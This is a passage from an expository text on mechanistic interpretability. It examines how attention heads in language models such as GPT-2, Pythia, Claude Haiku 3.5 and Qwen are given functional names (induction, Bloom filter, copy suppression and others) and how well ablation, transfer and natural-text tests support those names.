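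Another experiment estimates how much of a head's usefulness the induction rule covers. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described it in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer attention-only models, his team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the difference in loss between the intact and ablated head this recovered. For the previous-token head, perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token of the text and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token prefixes added another 10%. The label "previous-token head" was therefore close to a full description of where that head attends, but "induction head" left out at least a quarter of the attention pattern's effect on the loss.

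### Labels from a different copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored heads in five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models came from Pythia, an open family with public training data. Each test sequence contained a prefix of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the prefix again, after which the model had to produce the target.

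At the final position, the researchers measured each head's average attention to three places: the previous token (labelled "previous token", with a cut-off of 0.20), the start of the sequence ("BOS sink", 0.30) and the earlier occurrence of the current token ("induction", 0.15). They divided each score by its own cut-off to compare them. A head received a label if its score passed the cut-off and was at least 1.5 times the next highest after this division. If no score met both conditions, the head was labelled diffuse when its attention was widely spread, and otherwise took the label of its highest score if that score passed its cut-off. For example, a head that gave 30% of its attention to the previous token and 30% to the start would be a previous-token head, because 0.30 is 1.5 times the first cut-off and equal to the second.

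The "induction" label is used unusually here. As Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, it is based on attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern. They separately measured attention to the token after that occurrence, which is where induction requires a head to attend. Their percentages imply that about 27 of the 1,088 heads received the induction label, whereas 100 heads scored above 0.15 on the separate measure. The weights support the second measure, since the keys of those 100 heads read from earlier previous-token heads more strongly than the keys of other heads in the same layers do. Neither measure includes copying, and although the researchers computed a copying score from the OV circuit, they did not use it to assign roles.

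Switching to the correct position left the labels of 86.9% of heads unchanged. The other 13.1% is about 143 heads, which is more than the number labelled as induction heads by either test. Most of the agreement comes from sinks and diffuse heads, which make up between 71% and 94% of the heads in each model. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when the tests often disagree about a rare label.

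Other researchers had already published roles for heads in Pythia, but Bayat Makou and colleagues classified the heads again on their own inputs because, they argue, a head's role depends on the input distribution. Their labels describe what heads do while copying from lists of words, and even on this task the labels were somewhat unstable. When the researchers repeated the procedure with new words, 77% to 87% of heads kept the same label. Two random labellings with the same proportions would agree for roughly 31% to 52% of heads, so the labels are not arbitrary. Halving or doubling the cut-offs changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

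Conclusions about groups of heads were more robust. Previous-token heads were over-represented among the heads that a model used to copy both rare and common words. This held in all 25 combinations of model and cut-off, and was statistically significant in 20.

They also changed the task to see which rule a model was following. In one version, they moved the target from just after the first prefix to just before it. Pythia-160M's accuracy dropped from 98.7% to zero, and in 94.2% of cases the model predicted the word that now followed the first prefix. The model had evidently learned to copy the word after the prefix and could not adapt to copying the one before it.

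The paper's main result concerns naming components after the inputs used to find them. An automated search for copying circuits, which removes connections that have little effect on the output, found different circuits for rare and common words. But finding a connection only with rare words doesn't show that it specialises in them. When the researchers added the connections found for only one frequency band to a core shared by all the circuits, performance improved on every band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band where the search had found the connections and by 73 on the others. Only about 1% of these connections turned up in all three draws of words. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization.

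### The Bloom filter heads

Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, proposed that some attention heads work like Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact way for a program to check whether it has seen an item before. It consists of $m$ bits, all zero at first, and $k$ hash functions, each of which converts an item into a position among the bits. To store an item, the program sets the bits at its $k$ positions to one. To check an item, it looks at those $k$ bits. If any of them is zero, the item is certainly new. If all of them are one, the item is probably old, but other items may have set those bits between them. After $n$ items, the chance of such a false positive is approximately

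$$p \approx \left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k$$

Balogh first looked in GPT-2 small for heads that attend from a repeated word to its first occurrence. The test used 100 sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", plus versions with no repeated word or with a synonym in place of the repeat. A head qualified if its attention to the first occurrence averaged more than 0.05 and was more than three times the baseline, and if it missed fewer than 10% of repeats. Heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 qualified, with attention between 51 and 146 times the baseline. The next head reached only 2.7 times the baseline, so any cut-off between 2.7 and 51 would have selected the same four heads.

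Balogh then increased the number of distinct tokens in the context and counted how often each head responded to a new token, treating attention above 0.1 as a response. The false-positive rate of head 3.0 (L3H0 in the paper) closely followed the theoretical curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The fitted value of $m$ was 59, close to the 64 dimensions of a GPT-2 head's queries and keys. The formula also fitted better than four alternative curves.

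In that experiment, however, sequences with more distinct tokens were also longer. Balogh repeated it with every sequence padded to 200 tokens. The table gives each head's false-positive rate as the number of distinct tokens rises from 5 to 180.

| Head | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 180 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
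| 1.11 | 62.7% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Control heads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the values fitted earlier, the formula predicts a rate of about 2% for head 3.0 at five tokens. The actual rate was 100%, the same as for heads that nobody had proposed as Bloom filters. Balogh withdrew the label and reclassified 3.0 as a general prefix-attention head, which attends to everything earlier in the text. The formula had fitted the earlier data well, and better than rival curves, but this did not reveal the mistake because every curve was fitted to the same confounded data.

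Balogh attributes the original curve to sequence length, but a second control makes this doubtful. With 50 distinct tokens and lengths from 55 to 200, the rate for head 3.0 stayed at 100%. If length had produced the curve, varying length alone should have reproduced at least part of it. The source of the curve is therefore unclear, but whatever the source, the curve is no longer evidence that head 3.0 is a Bloom filter.

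The replacement name is also doubtful, because a head that attended to everything earlier would not give a repeated word 51 times the baseline attention. Two of the three control heads with the same 100% rate are 5.5 and 6.9, the induction heads from the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. The induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model attend to the first token when they find no match. If 5.5 and 6.9 do this too, and the test adds up attention over the whole prefix, it would count this attention as a false positive. Head 3.0 might be doing the same. Wang and colleagues listed it as a duplicate-token head, although it is only 50th of 144 in Balogh's ranking of the heads by duplicate-token score.

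Of the three remaining heads, the name fits head 1.11 best, but the evidence is thin. Balogh reports an $R^2$ of 1.0 for this head, from five measurements. Three are at 100% and a fourth is at 97.3%, so a formula with two adjustable parameters would almost certainly fit them. The fitted number of hash functions is 0.86, but a real Bloom filter needs at least one.

Heads 0.1 and 0.5 do not fit the Bloom filter formula. A classical Bloom filter with 64 bits would give false positives more than 94% of the time after 180 tokens, but these heads stay at or below 4%. Balogh accepts the mismatch and calls them high-capacity membership filters whose mechanism is still unknown.

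Unlike a Bloom filter, which saves space by merging all its items into one set of bits and therefore fills up, an attention head has a separate key for every earlier position. Its weights also pick out particular positions, while a Bloom filter gives only a yes or no. Ordinary matching between queries and keys could explain why heads 0.1 and 0.5 make so few errors. It could also explain another of Balogh's results, that the heads respond less to a new word as its embedding becomes less similar to the earlier word's.

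Balogh describes the evidence as "behavioral rather than mechanistic" and did not analyse the QK weights. The three heads rank first, second and fourth in GPT-2 small by duplicate-token score, so their behaviour already has a name. Balogh argues for the new name "Bloom filter head" because they respond to repeated tokens of any kind, with a generalisation index of 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the other heads in the top fifteen. But this compares the strongest duplicate-token heads with weaker ones. Mean ablation of the four original candidates also worsened the model's predictions slightly more on sentences without repeats than on sentences with them, so these heads probably do more than detect repeats. The measurements support the label "duplicate-token head" but not the claim about mechanism that "Bloom filter head" adds.

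### Controls for a score

A score means little without a matched null, which is the score expected from a head that lacks the behaviour. On the eight-token sequence above, a head that spread its attention evenly over the available positions would score 0.16, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.15. On two copies of a 25-token block, the same head would score about 0.03. A closer-matched null comes from scoring the head at the same positions in a sequence of the same length whose second half is new random tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues made inputs of this kind for their circuit search by replacing the repeated prefix with other words of similar frequency. Balogh ran the first test on an untrained copy of GPT-2 small, and no heads qualified.

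The sequence without repetition also helps detect a confound in the prefix-matching score. When every block has 25 tokens, the correct target is always 24 positions back, so a head that always attended 24 positions back would score as a perfect induction head on two copies. But it would score just as well without the repetition. Varying the block length would also expose it. Very short blocks make the problem worse. In A B A B, the correct target is the previous token, so any previous-token head passes.

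A second input distribution should differ in kind from the first, because more random sequences would share the same faults. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Tom Lieberum reports trying a long Harry Potter passage with its first paragraph repeated. Head 21.20 of GPT-2 XL attended to the correct target from almost every token in the repeated paragraph. Balogh moved from template sentences to 761 Wikipedia passages, where the four candidate heads gave repeated tokens 15 to 54 times as much attention as other tokens. Ordinary heads from the same layers gave them 0.6 times as much on average. Head 3.0 also passed this check, at 15.4 times, so testing on a second distribution doesn't replace looking for confounds.

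Researchers should state the cut-off with the label and say how changing it affects the list of heads. In Balogh's first test, any cut-off between 2.7 and 51 times the baseline gives the same four heads. Where the scores form a continuum, the list changes with the cut-off, so others cannot reproduce a count of induction heads reported without it. "Prefix-matching score above 0.3 on two copies of 25 random tokens" is longer than "induction head", but it lets another researcher run the same test and check the list.

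## Checking the name against ordinary text

Researchers chose repeated random tokens and indirect object identification (IOI) sentences as inputs, and most of what a language model reads looks nothing like them. Christopher Olah, who worked on "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", says a narrow choice of inputs misled him in Anthropic's early days. He studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and he immediately saw patterns and began to form partial explanations of what some components did. Those explanations no longer held when he went back to the full range of training text, because all of these components also did other things, often as their main role. He calls this a very casual investigation, but more careful work has since changed what researchers think several named heads do.

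### Starting from text and returning to it

To check a name, a researcher runs the model on a large sample of ordinary text and looks at the passages where the head attends and writes most strongly. Both matter because a head can attend heavily to a token and write almost nothing. The researcher uses these passages to form a hypothesis about what the head does, tests it on constructed inputs that differ in only one detail, and then checks how many passages in fresh text fit the hypothesis.

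A head's name also needs checking on fresh text, because built inputs can show that the head responds to something but not how much of its activity that response accounts for. The passages where the head is most active can mislead too, because its weaker activity may follow a different rule. The fresh text should therefore include passages where the head is only moderately active.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present an interactive tool for this work and use it on four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's models. The tool displays a head's attention patterns across many passages. It also breaks the model's activations down into features, which are directions that a separately trained network has picked out and that often correspond to something a person can describe, such as "the current token is a line break". Suppose the vector at the query position contains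 features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the vector at the key position contains features $f_n$ with strengths $b_n$. The attention score, before scaling, is then roughly

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j \;\approx\; \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \; f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K f_n$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so the largest terms indicate why the head attended where it did. The tool does the same for the OV circuit, matching features at the attended token with features in the head's output. Luger and colleagues have published the interface, with a demonstration on every head of Gemma 3 1B, an open model from Google.

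### Induction that matches by sound

Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads in Haiku 3.5 by computing a prefix-matching score on a standard dataset instead of repeated random tokens. The high-scoring heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers often did fuzzy induction.

In a poem, one of the fuzzy heads attended from the second "I'm" to the token that had followed the first "I'm", as an induction head should. But its strongest attention was from the word "gleam", which had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream".

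The features show that the head connected the two positions by rhyme. The most important feature on the query side represented an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the most important on the key side represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break from the attended position to the output, as it does in literal induction, so only the QK circuit's matching was loose.

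"Induction head" is still a reasonable name for this head, provided the reader doesn't assume the match has to be exact. A prefix-matching score counts only exact matches, even on ordinary text, so a head that mostly matched rhymes could score poorly and be left off the list. Luger and colleagues found other heads that matched words across languages, words with their opposites, the first item of one list with the first item of another, and "aunt" with "uncle". They give the full breakdown into features for the rhyme in one poem, so the evidence that this head matched by sound there is stronger than the evidence that it usually does.

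### A head with three unrelated jobs

Earlier research on Haiku 3.5 had identified "line width" heads, which help the model track the length of the current line. One of them, in an early layer, attends from a line break to the previous line break and works out the width with help from character-counting heads in the layer before. When Luger and colleagues looked at this head on ordinary text, they found two more behaviours. The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also links the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

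Tokens that look different to a person can produce similar activations, so the three behaviours might be a single behaviour within the head. To check this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at the token pairs where it wrote most strongly. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a way to generate hypotheses, since activations can differ along a direction that has no effect on the attention score. But they could also classify most of the passages they browsed as one of the three behaviours, and they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic.

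They then looked more closely at the years. Individual examples paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had shown this limit. Someone who had renamed the component after reading a few dozen passages, perhaps as a head that joins split years, would have been wrong about 1987 to 1999, at least in that prompt.

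The original name correctly describes one of the head's behaviours but leaves out two unrelated ones. Someone relying on the name might ablate the head to stop the model from tracking line width. This would also interfere with how the model processes long words and dates, so any change in its predictions could come from either effect.

Gould and colleagues had already reported something similar for successor heads in 2023. Their test feeds a head one token at a time, after the first MLP layer has processed it, and reads off the logits that the head's OV circuit would produce. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it raises the logit for "Tuesday" more than the logit for any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2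 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

This test can't detect other behaviours. It compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so a head that raised an unrelated word even more would still pass. It is also weighted towards numerals, which make up 200 of the 294 tokens on the basic list, so a head that incremented only numerals could qualify. On natural text, Gould and colleagues found that successor heads help with tasks such as predicting the next number in a numbered list. They found that the heads also do other things, such as completing acronyms, and describe them as polysemantic.

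Gould and colleagues have some evidence for counting incrementing days and incrementing numbers as one behaviour and completing acronyms as another. It comes from head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B, which had the highest successor score in that model. They trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of a numeral from the vector that the head receives. Without further training, the classifier also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences, treating "February", for example, as a 2. The model apparently stores a token's place in its sequence in a shared format, so one operation could increment all of them, whereas acronyms have no obvious connection with that format.

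In another early case, from 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak traced the circuit that a four-layer attention-only transformer uses to complete Python docstrings, the notes that explain what a function does. They found that one head had two roles, and the narrow task was enough to reveal both.

### One general job under a narrow name

The "answer selection" head of Haiku 3.5 got its name from research on multiple-choice questions. When the model is about to answer, the head attends to the correct option and copies its label to the output. But none of the passages where the head was most active contained a multiple-choice question. Luger and colleagues were not surprised, because such questions are rare in the data and a model is unlikely to devote a whole head to them.

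This time the token patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of the middle layers. PCA did not help either, since the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. The features were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification function and a dialogue between two speakers, the head matched a query meaning roughly "about to produce content of this kind" with a key meaning "this is the relevant content", and then copied that content. Their best guess is that the head helps the model repeat earlier context by identifying which entity is about to come up.

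However, the three passages used different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice answers never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore have one general behaviour, or many separate behaviours that happen to follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix $W_K$ and looked for other features that pointed the same way after the same multiplication. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ can be almost perpendicular in the residual stream while $W_K f_1$ and $W_K f_2$ are nearly parallel. Since the attention score depends on a key only through its product with the query, the two features then affect the score in nearly the same way, apart from their strength, even though the rest of the model can distinguish them.

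The features closest to "correct answer" also marked content as relevant, in contexts well beyond multiple choice. The result was similar on the query side. When Luger and colleagues repeated the analysis for one of the year features in the line width head, the nearest features were all about years. These results would be expected if the line width head performs its tasks separately and the answer selection head has only one task.

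Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced that the component has only one role. They examined a handful of examples and do not have a description precise enough to test. With a precise description, a person or another model could check the dataset for passages that didn't fit. "Identifies relevant content" is so loose that almost any passage could seem to fit.

Even so, the name "answer selection" is probably inaccurate in a different way from "line width". Olah illustrates the difference with a hypothetical neuron that someone calls a golden retriever detector, but that turns out to respond to U-shaped floppy ears on several breeds of dog. This neuron does one thing, and the researcher was wrong about what it was. A polysemantic neuron or head does several things, so a theory that is correct about one of them still leaves out the others.

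The remedies differ too. The line width head needs a longer label that lists its behaviours, or a way to divide it into parts, while the answer selection head needs a broader label that replaces the old one. Adding "also active on dialogue and sentiment" to the old label would make the head look as if it did several unrelated jobs. To decide which remedy a head needs, the researcher has to find out whether it processes the passages outside its label in the same way as those the label covers. Finding passages outside the label isn't enough, because both kinds of error produce them.

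### A rule that works on built sentences

The fourth head in *HeadVis* was most active on names of places, people and teams, but its attention was hard to interpret. In a passage about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. This suggested that the head might avoid pairs that belong together. In test sentences written by Luger and colleagues, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. In a list of countries, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia.

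A more systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each of which listed five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If its attention did not depend on which country each city was in, this would happen in about one sentence in five.

They also found the rule in the head's QK circuit. They took the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the mean from each set. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's matrices reverse the relationship. In these sentences, then, the head mainly reduces attention to the country's own cities,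 which shifts that attention elsewhere. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

When Luger and colleagues returned to ordinary text, the rule did not fit nearly as well. Some of the passages that activated the head most weren't about places. Others mentioned only places in the same region, with none that stood out. For many passages, they could not easily tell whether the rule applied. They think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, which is a much weaker claim than a reader might infer from the 98%. That figure measures how reliably the head follows the rule in sentences built to trigger it, so it doesn't show how often ordinary text does.

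One puzzling passage, about a trip to Zambia, did fit the rule. From "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head put 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which can't be explained from the tokens alone. The most important pair of features was Ivory Coast on the query side and Zambia on the key side. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a". This is K-composition, the same kind of connection that links a previous-token head to an induction head.

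Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other place names. Attention to "a" fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. It was usually higher with the 51 other African countries, with a median of 0.27. This supports the rule, but 0.27 is still far below 0.87. Neither Ivory Coast nor any of those countries is Zambian, so something besides membership of the same set must affect how strongly the head attends.

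### From "negative name mover" to copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are called "negative name movers" because they make the correct answer, "Mary", less likely. The name describes what they do on the task, but it makes them look like a mistake, since it isn't clear why training would produce heads that do this.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found an explanation by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web text that GPT-2 was trained on. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war". Earlier parts of the model tend to predict words that have already appeared, so they predict "love". Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its logit, which leaves more probability for other words, including "war". McDougall and colleagues call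 this copy suppression.

In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary". Here the copied word is correct, but the suppression is too weak to change the model's answer. The head would do the same to "Adobe" or "Beijing", but the IOI task used people's names.

McDougall and colleagues first looked for the places in OpenWebText where ablating the head did most damage. They took the 5% of predictions on which it had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit to the model, and checked a sample against three conditions:

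- Before the head acts, one of the model's ten most likely next tokens, according to the logit lens, has already appeared in the text.
- That token is one of the two that the head attends to most.
- That token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most.

The sample met all three conditions in 80% of cases. But it included only the predictions where the head mattered most, and the conditions may describe a pattern without explaining it. So McDougall and colleagues also examined the weights.

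For the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token, for each of the about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of them, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. When the head attended strongly to a token in OpenWebText, the same was true 78% of the time, so the weights were a fairly good guide to what the head does on real text.

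The QK circuit was harder to test. The hypothesis is that the head looks for the token the model is about to predict, so McDougall and colleagues used that token's unembedding vector as the query. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key was the key for the same token. Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, this result could mean only that the head matches a token with earlier copies of itself, like a duplicate-token head. The match was much weaker when they used the current token's representation as the query instead, which is evidence against this explanation.

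The last test measured how much of the head's effect copy suppression accounts for. McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and checked how closely the model's predictions matched the originals. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with an average. From the output they kept, they retained only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token.

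They compared the model's normal distribution over next tokens, $\pi$, with the altered distribution $\pi'$, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi(t)\,\log\frac{\pi(t)}{\pi'(t)}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are the same. Let $\bar D_{\text{CS}}$ be its average over OpenWebText when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar D_{\text{MA}}$ its average when mean ablation removes all of the head's direct effect on the output. Then

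$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{CS}}}{\bar D_{\text{MA}}}$$

Restricting both which tokens the head could draw on and what it could write preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the tokens preserved 95.2%, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained effect therefore seems to come from what the head writes when it attends to a token that the model is predicting.

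The 76.9% is a share of the head's effect on the model's predictions, so it doesn't mean the head suppresses copying 76.9% of the time. Passages where the head has a large effect count for more, and the account also works better on them. In the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changed most, the account explained 88.1% of the effect. The measure covers only the head's direct path to the output, although most of the head's effect on the loss takes that path. The test also used the head's actual attention weights for the tokens that were kept, so the account doesn't predict how strongly the head will attend. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely when copy suppression happens or how strong it will be. A stricter test, which also limited the queries to information about predicted tokens, preserved less of the effect.

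Even with these gaps, the evidence for the new name is much stronger than for the other heads in this section, because it includes a specific mechanism, the weights that implement it, and a measurement of its share of the effect on ordinary text. The new name also connects observations that had seemed separate. Olsson and colleagues had found heads in large models that locate a repeated prefix and lower the logit of the token that followed it, the reverse of induction. Head 10.7 does this more than any other head in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens, and it also ranks first for copy suppression on IOI sentences. A researcher who had tested it only on random tokens might have called it an anti-induction head, which would have been too narrow in a different way.

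"Copy suppression" also supports a prediction that "negative name mover" does not. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", head 10.7 should have nothing to suppress, so ablating the name movers should hurt the model less than expected. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation for this ablation. Backup heads contributed much of the rest by a different mechanism.

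McDougall and colleagues also considered why the head exists. Removing its direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident overall, so the head might have formed to keep the model's confidence in check, and one could then call it a calibration head. But it might instead have formed to correct naive copying, with better calibration as a side effect. They had no evidence that settled the question, and named the head for what it does.

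The name is less certain in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test identified two of the three heads that most reduced the model's preference for the right answer on IOI. Some Pythia models have heads that suppress copying more weakly. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in these models, so "copy suppression" is a behavioural label for those heads.

### Whether induction heads mostly do induction

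Task names often turn out to be incomplete, so "induction head" might be incomplete too. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum, raised this with Olah. The commenter argued that the mechanism in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" also came from looking at heads on a particular kind of input, and that the same heads do an unknown amount of something else. The commenter accepted that the difference of degree is large, since opportunities for induction are far more common in text than IOI sentences are.

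Olah moderately disagreed. He thinks most induction heads are "at least primarily induction heads", though they may also do some other things. He considers previous-token heads an even clearer case, especially in larger models. He bases this mainly on looking at how the heads behave on many random passages, which he says he did not do very rigorously.

The commenter had cited the causal scrubbing experiments, in which the two-head account of induction scored poorly. Olah replied that these experiments mostly refined the account of what the heads do, for example by showing that they match longer prefixes, and did not show that the heads do many unrelated things. The commenter came to agree that the experiments probably addressed a different question. An account can score poorly because the head also does other things, or because the account describes the head's one function badly, as with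 the golden retriever detector.

Olah also argues that a label can be useful even if it is only mostly true. If a head's other behaviours are weak, they will interfere only slightly with an analysis of its main one. It is a bigger problem if a component that seems to detect multiples of seven turns out to respond more strongly to something else on broader text. He admits that it is hard to tell whether a head has only one behaviour or also has some weaker ones, and says that induction heads could well have weaker ones.

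The rhyming head in Haiku 3.5 mildly supports Olah's view, because its unexpected behaviour turned out to be a looser form of induction. But Luger and colleagues presented it as a clean example, so it is little evidence of what is typical. The line width head is a reason for caution, because it did do the job it was named for, but its other two jobs were found only by checking it on ordinary text.

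McDougall and colleagues' method could be used to quantify "primarily". A researcher would remove everything an induction head does except attending to tokens that follow a match and copying them, then measure how much of its effect on ordinary text remains. The result would depend on whether rhymes and translations count as matches, so the researcher would have to decide that first. Adam Scherlis's team did something similar in two-layer models when they idealised an induction head's attention. To get a figure for an induction head in a large model, someone would have to run the test on that head.

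## Testing whether the head plays the role its name gives it

Suppose a model gets clock arithmetic wrong when someone removes one of its heads, and the head's output differs between questions about later and earlier times. A researcher might call it a time-arithmetic head, or make the stronger claim that it signals whether the model should add or subtract. Philip Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied a head much like this in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and found that the evidence did not support the stronger claim.

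### Four tests

Quirke separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often run together.

Ablation tests whether a head is necessary. Quirke set a head's output to zero at every position and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. He then subtracted the largest fall on any other kind of question, so a head the model needs for everything would score low. A high score shows the model's answers depend on the head, but not what the head contributes.

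A task is decodable from a head if a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output. Quirke's classifier identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy from the outputs of the five most selective heads for each task. But random heads from the same layers separated the kinds of question at least as well. Task information is evidently available in many places, and the model may not use it everywhere a classifier can find it.

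For same-prompt repair, the researcher ablates a head, then puts its original output back at some positions only. If $D$ is the damage from the full ablation and $D'$ is the damage that remains, then

$$\text{repair} = \frac{D - D'}{D}$$

A value near one means that the model depends on the head at the restored positions, whether it is reading the question there or producing the answer. Because the restored output comes from the same prompt, it contains everything the head normally writes at those positions, so restoring it successfully doesn't show which part matters.

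Cross-prompt transfer is a more demanding test. The researcher records a head's output on a prompt that asks for addition and inserts it into a prompt that asks for subtraction. If the output carries the request to add, the model should now give the sum. Quirke included two controls, one in which both prompts ask for the same operation but are written differently, and another in which they ask for different operations but have the same answer. He also required the model's preferred answer to change, because a small shift in probability shows only that the inserted output had some influence.

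### The time-arithmetic case

The questions asked what time it would be some hours before or after a given time. Ablating the five most selective heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (units of the natural logarithm), dividing its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats, which divides the probability by about 1.6. The five heads therefore matter much more for time questions than for the others.

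The leading head of the five is 0.0, in the first layer. Ablating it caused damage, of which 0.82 was repaired by restoring the head's output at the prompt positions and only 0.06 by restoring it at the answer positions. So far, the evidence is consistent with this head helping the model identify what the question asks for.

When Quirke moved the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. This does not show that the head carried the instruction to add, because the rise was 1.338 nats when both prompts asked for the same operation. That control had no new operation to carry over, so something else in the source prompt must have caused the rise. Impossible and wrongly formatted answers also became more likely. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context from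 the source prompt.

The head's location makes this less surprising. A first-layer head receives only token embeddings and positions, so its outputs can carry information about which words and numbers the source prompt contained, but later layers would still have to compute the answer. The results support a description like "a first-layer head that Qwen needs while processing time questions" rather than "time-addition head".

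Head 23.12 of the same model shows that even a modest task name can fail. It was the head most selective for arithmetic, and restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of the damage. On a larger set of 120 arithmetic prompts, ablating it turned 9.2% of the answers from right to wrong, but the figure for the worst-affected control task was 10%, mostly because of time questions. Quirke describes the head as supporting the answer and drops the claim that it is specific to arithmetic.

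### What the failed transfers leave open

None of the heads Quirke tested passed all four tests. In Mistral 7B, restoring head 25.12 at the prompt positions repaired all the damage to date questions, but moving its output to another prompt changed the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001. In Llama 3 8B, one of the heads for comparing numbers moved the score 0.21 nats in the wrong direction.

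Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls on about eight of the 15 combinations of model and kind of question, covering each of the three models and five kinds at least once. Each kind had only 25 questions with fixed templates, and the confidence intervals for the original head transfers are incomplete.

A failed transfer also means little unless the method can detect a state that is present. In the first of two checks on this, Quirke added a function vector, a compact activation that represents a task, to prompts for Qwen. He computed the vector from prompts with worked examples. It raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the new prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. All the head transfers were of this harder kind, since each target prompt already asked for another operation.

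For the second check, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state that represented the operation. Changing this state raised how often the model followed the substituted operation from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest random control reached 0.33. The model formed no strong state of this kind in the other two runs, so they could not test the method. The successful run shows that the intervention can override an instruction in principle, but the state was in the residual stream of a tiny model.

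Neither check shows that the method would find an operation in a single head's output in a 7-billion-parameter model. The operation could also be spread over several heads, or the MLP layers could carry it. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that these models lack a portable state for choosing an operation.

### Which names need to pass a transfer test

It is fair to require evidence of transfer when a head's name implies that its output carries something reusable. The name "function-vector head" implies that the output represents a task, and a representation of a task should have some effect in another prompt. Quirke requires all four kinds of evidence only for claims of this kind.

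Many other names describe an operation that the head performs. A previous-token head moves information about the preceding token, following a rule stored in its weights. If a researcher copies the head's output into the model's run on a different text, this transfers information about a token in the first text but not the operation itself. To test the name, the researcher would change the input and check whether the head still attends one token back.

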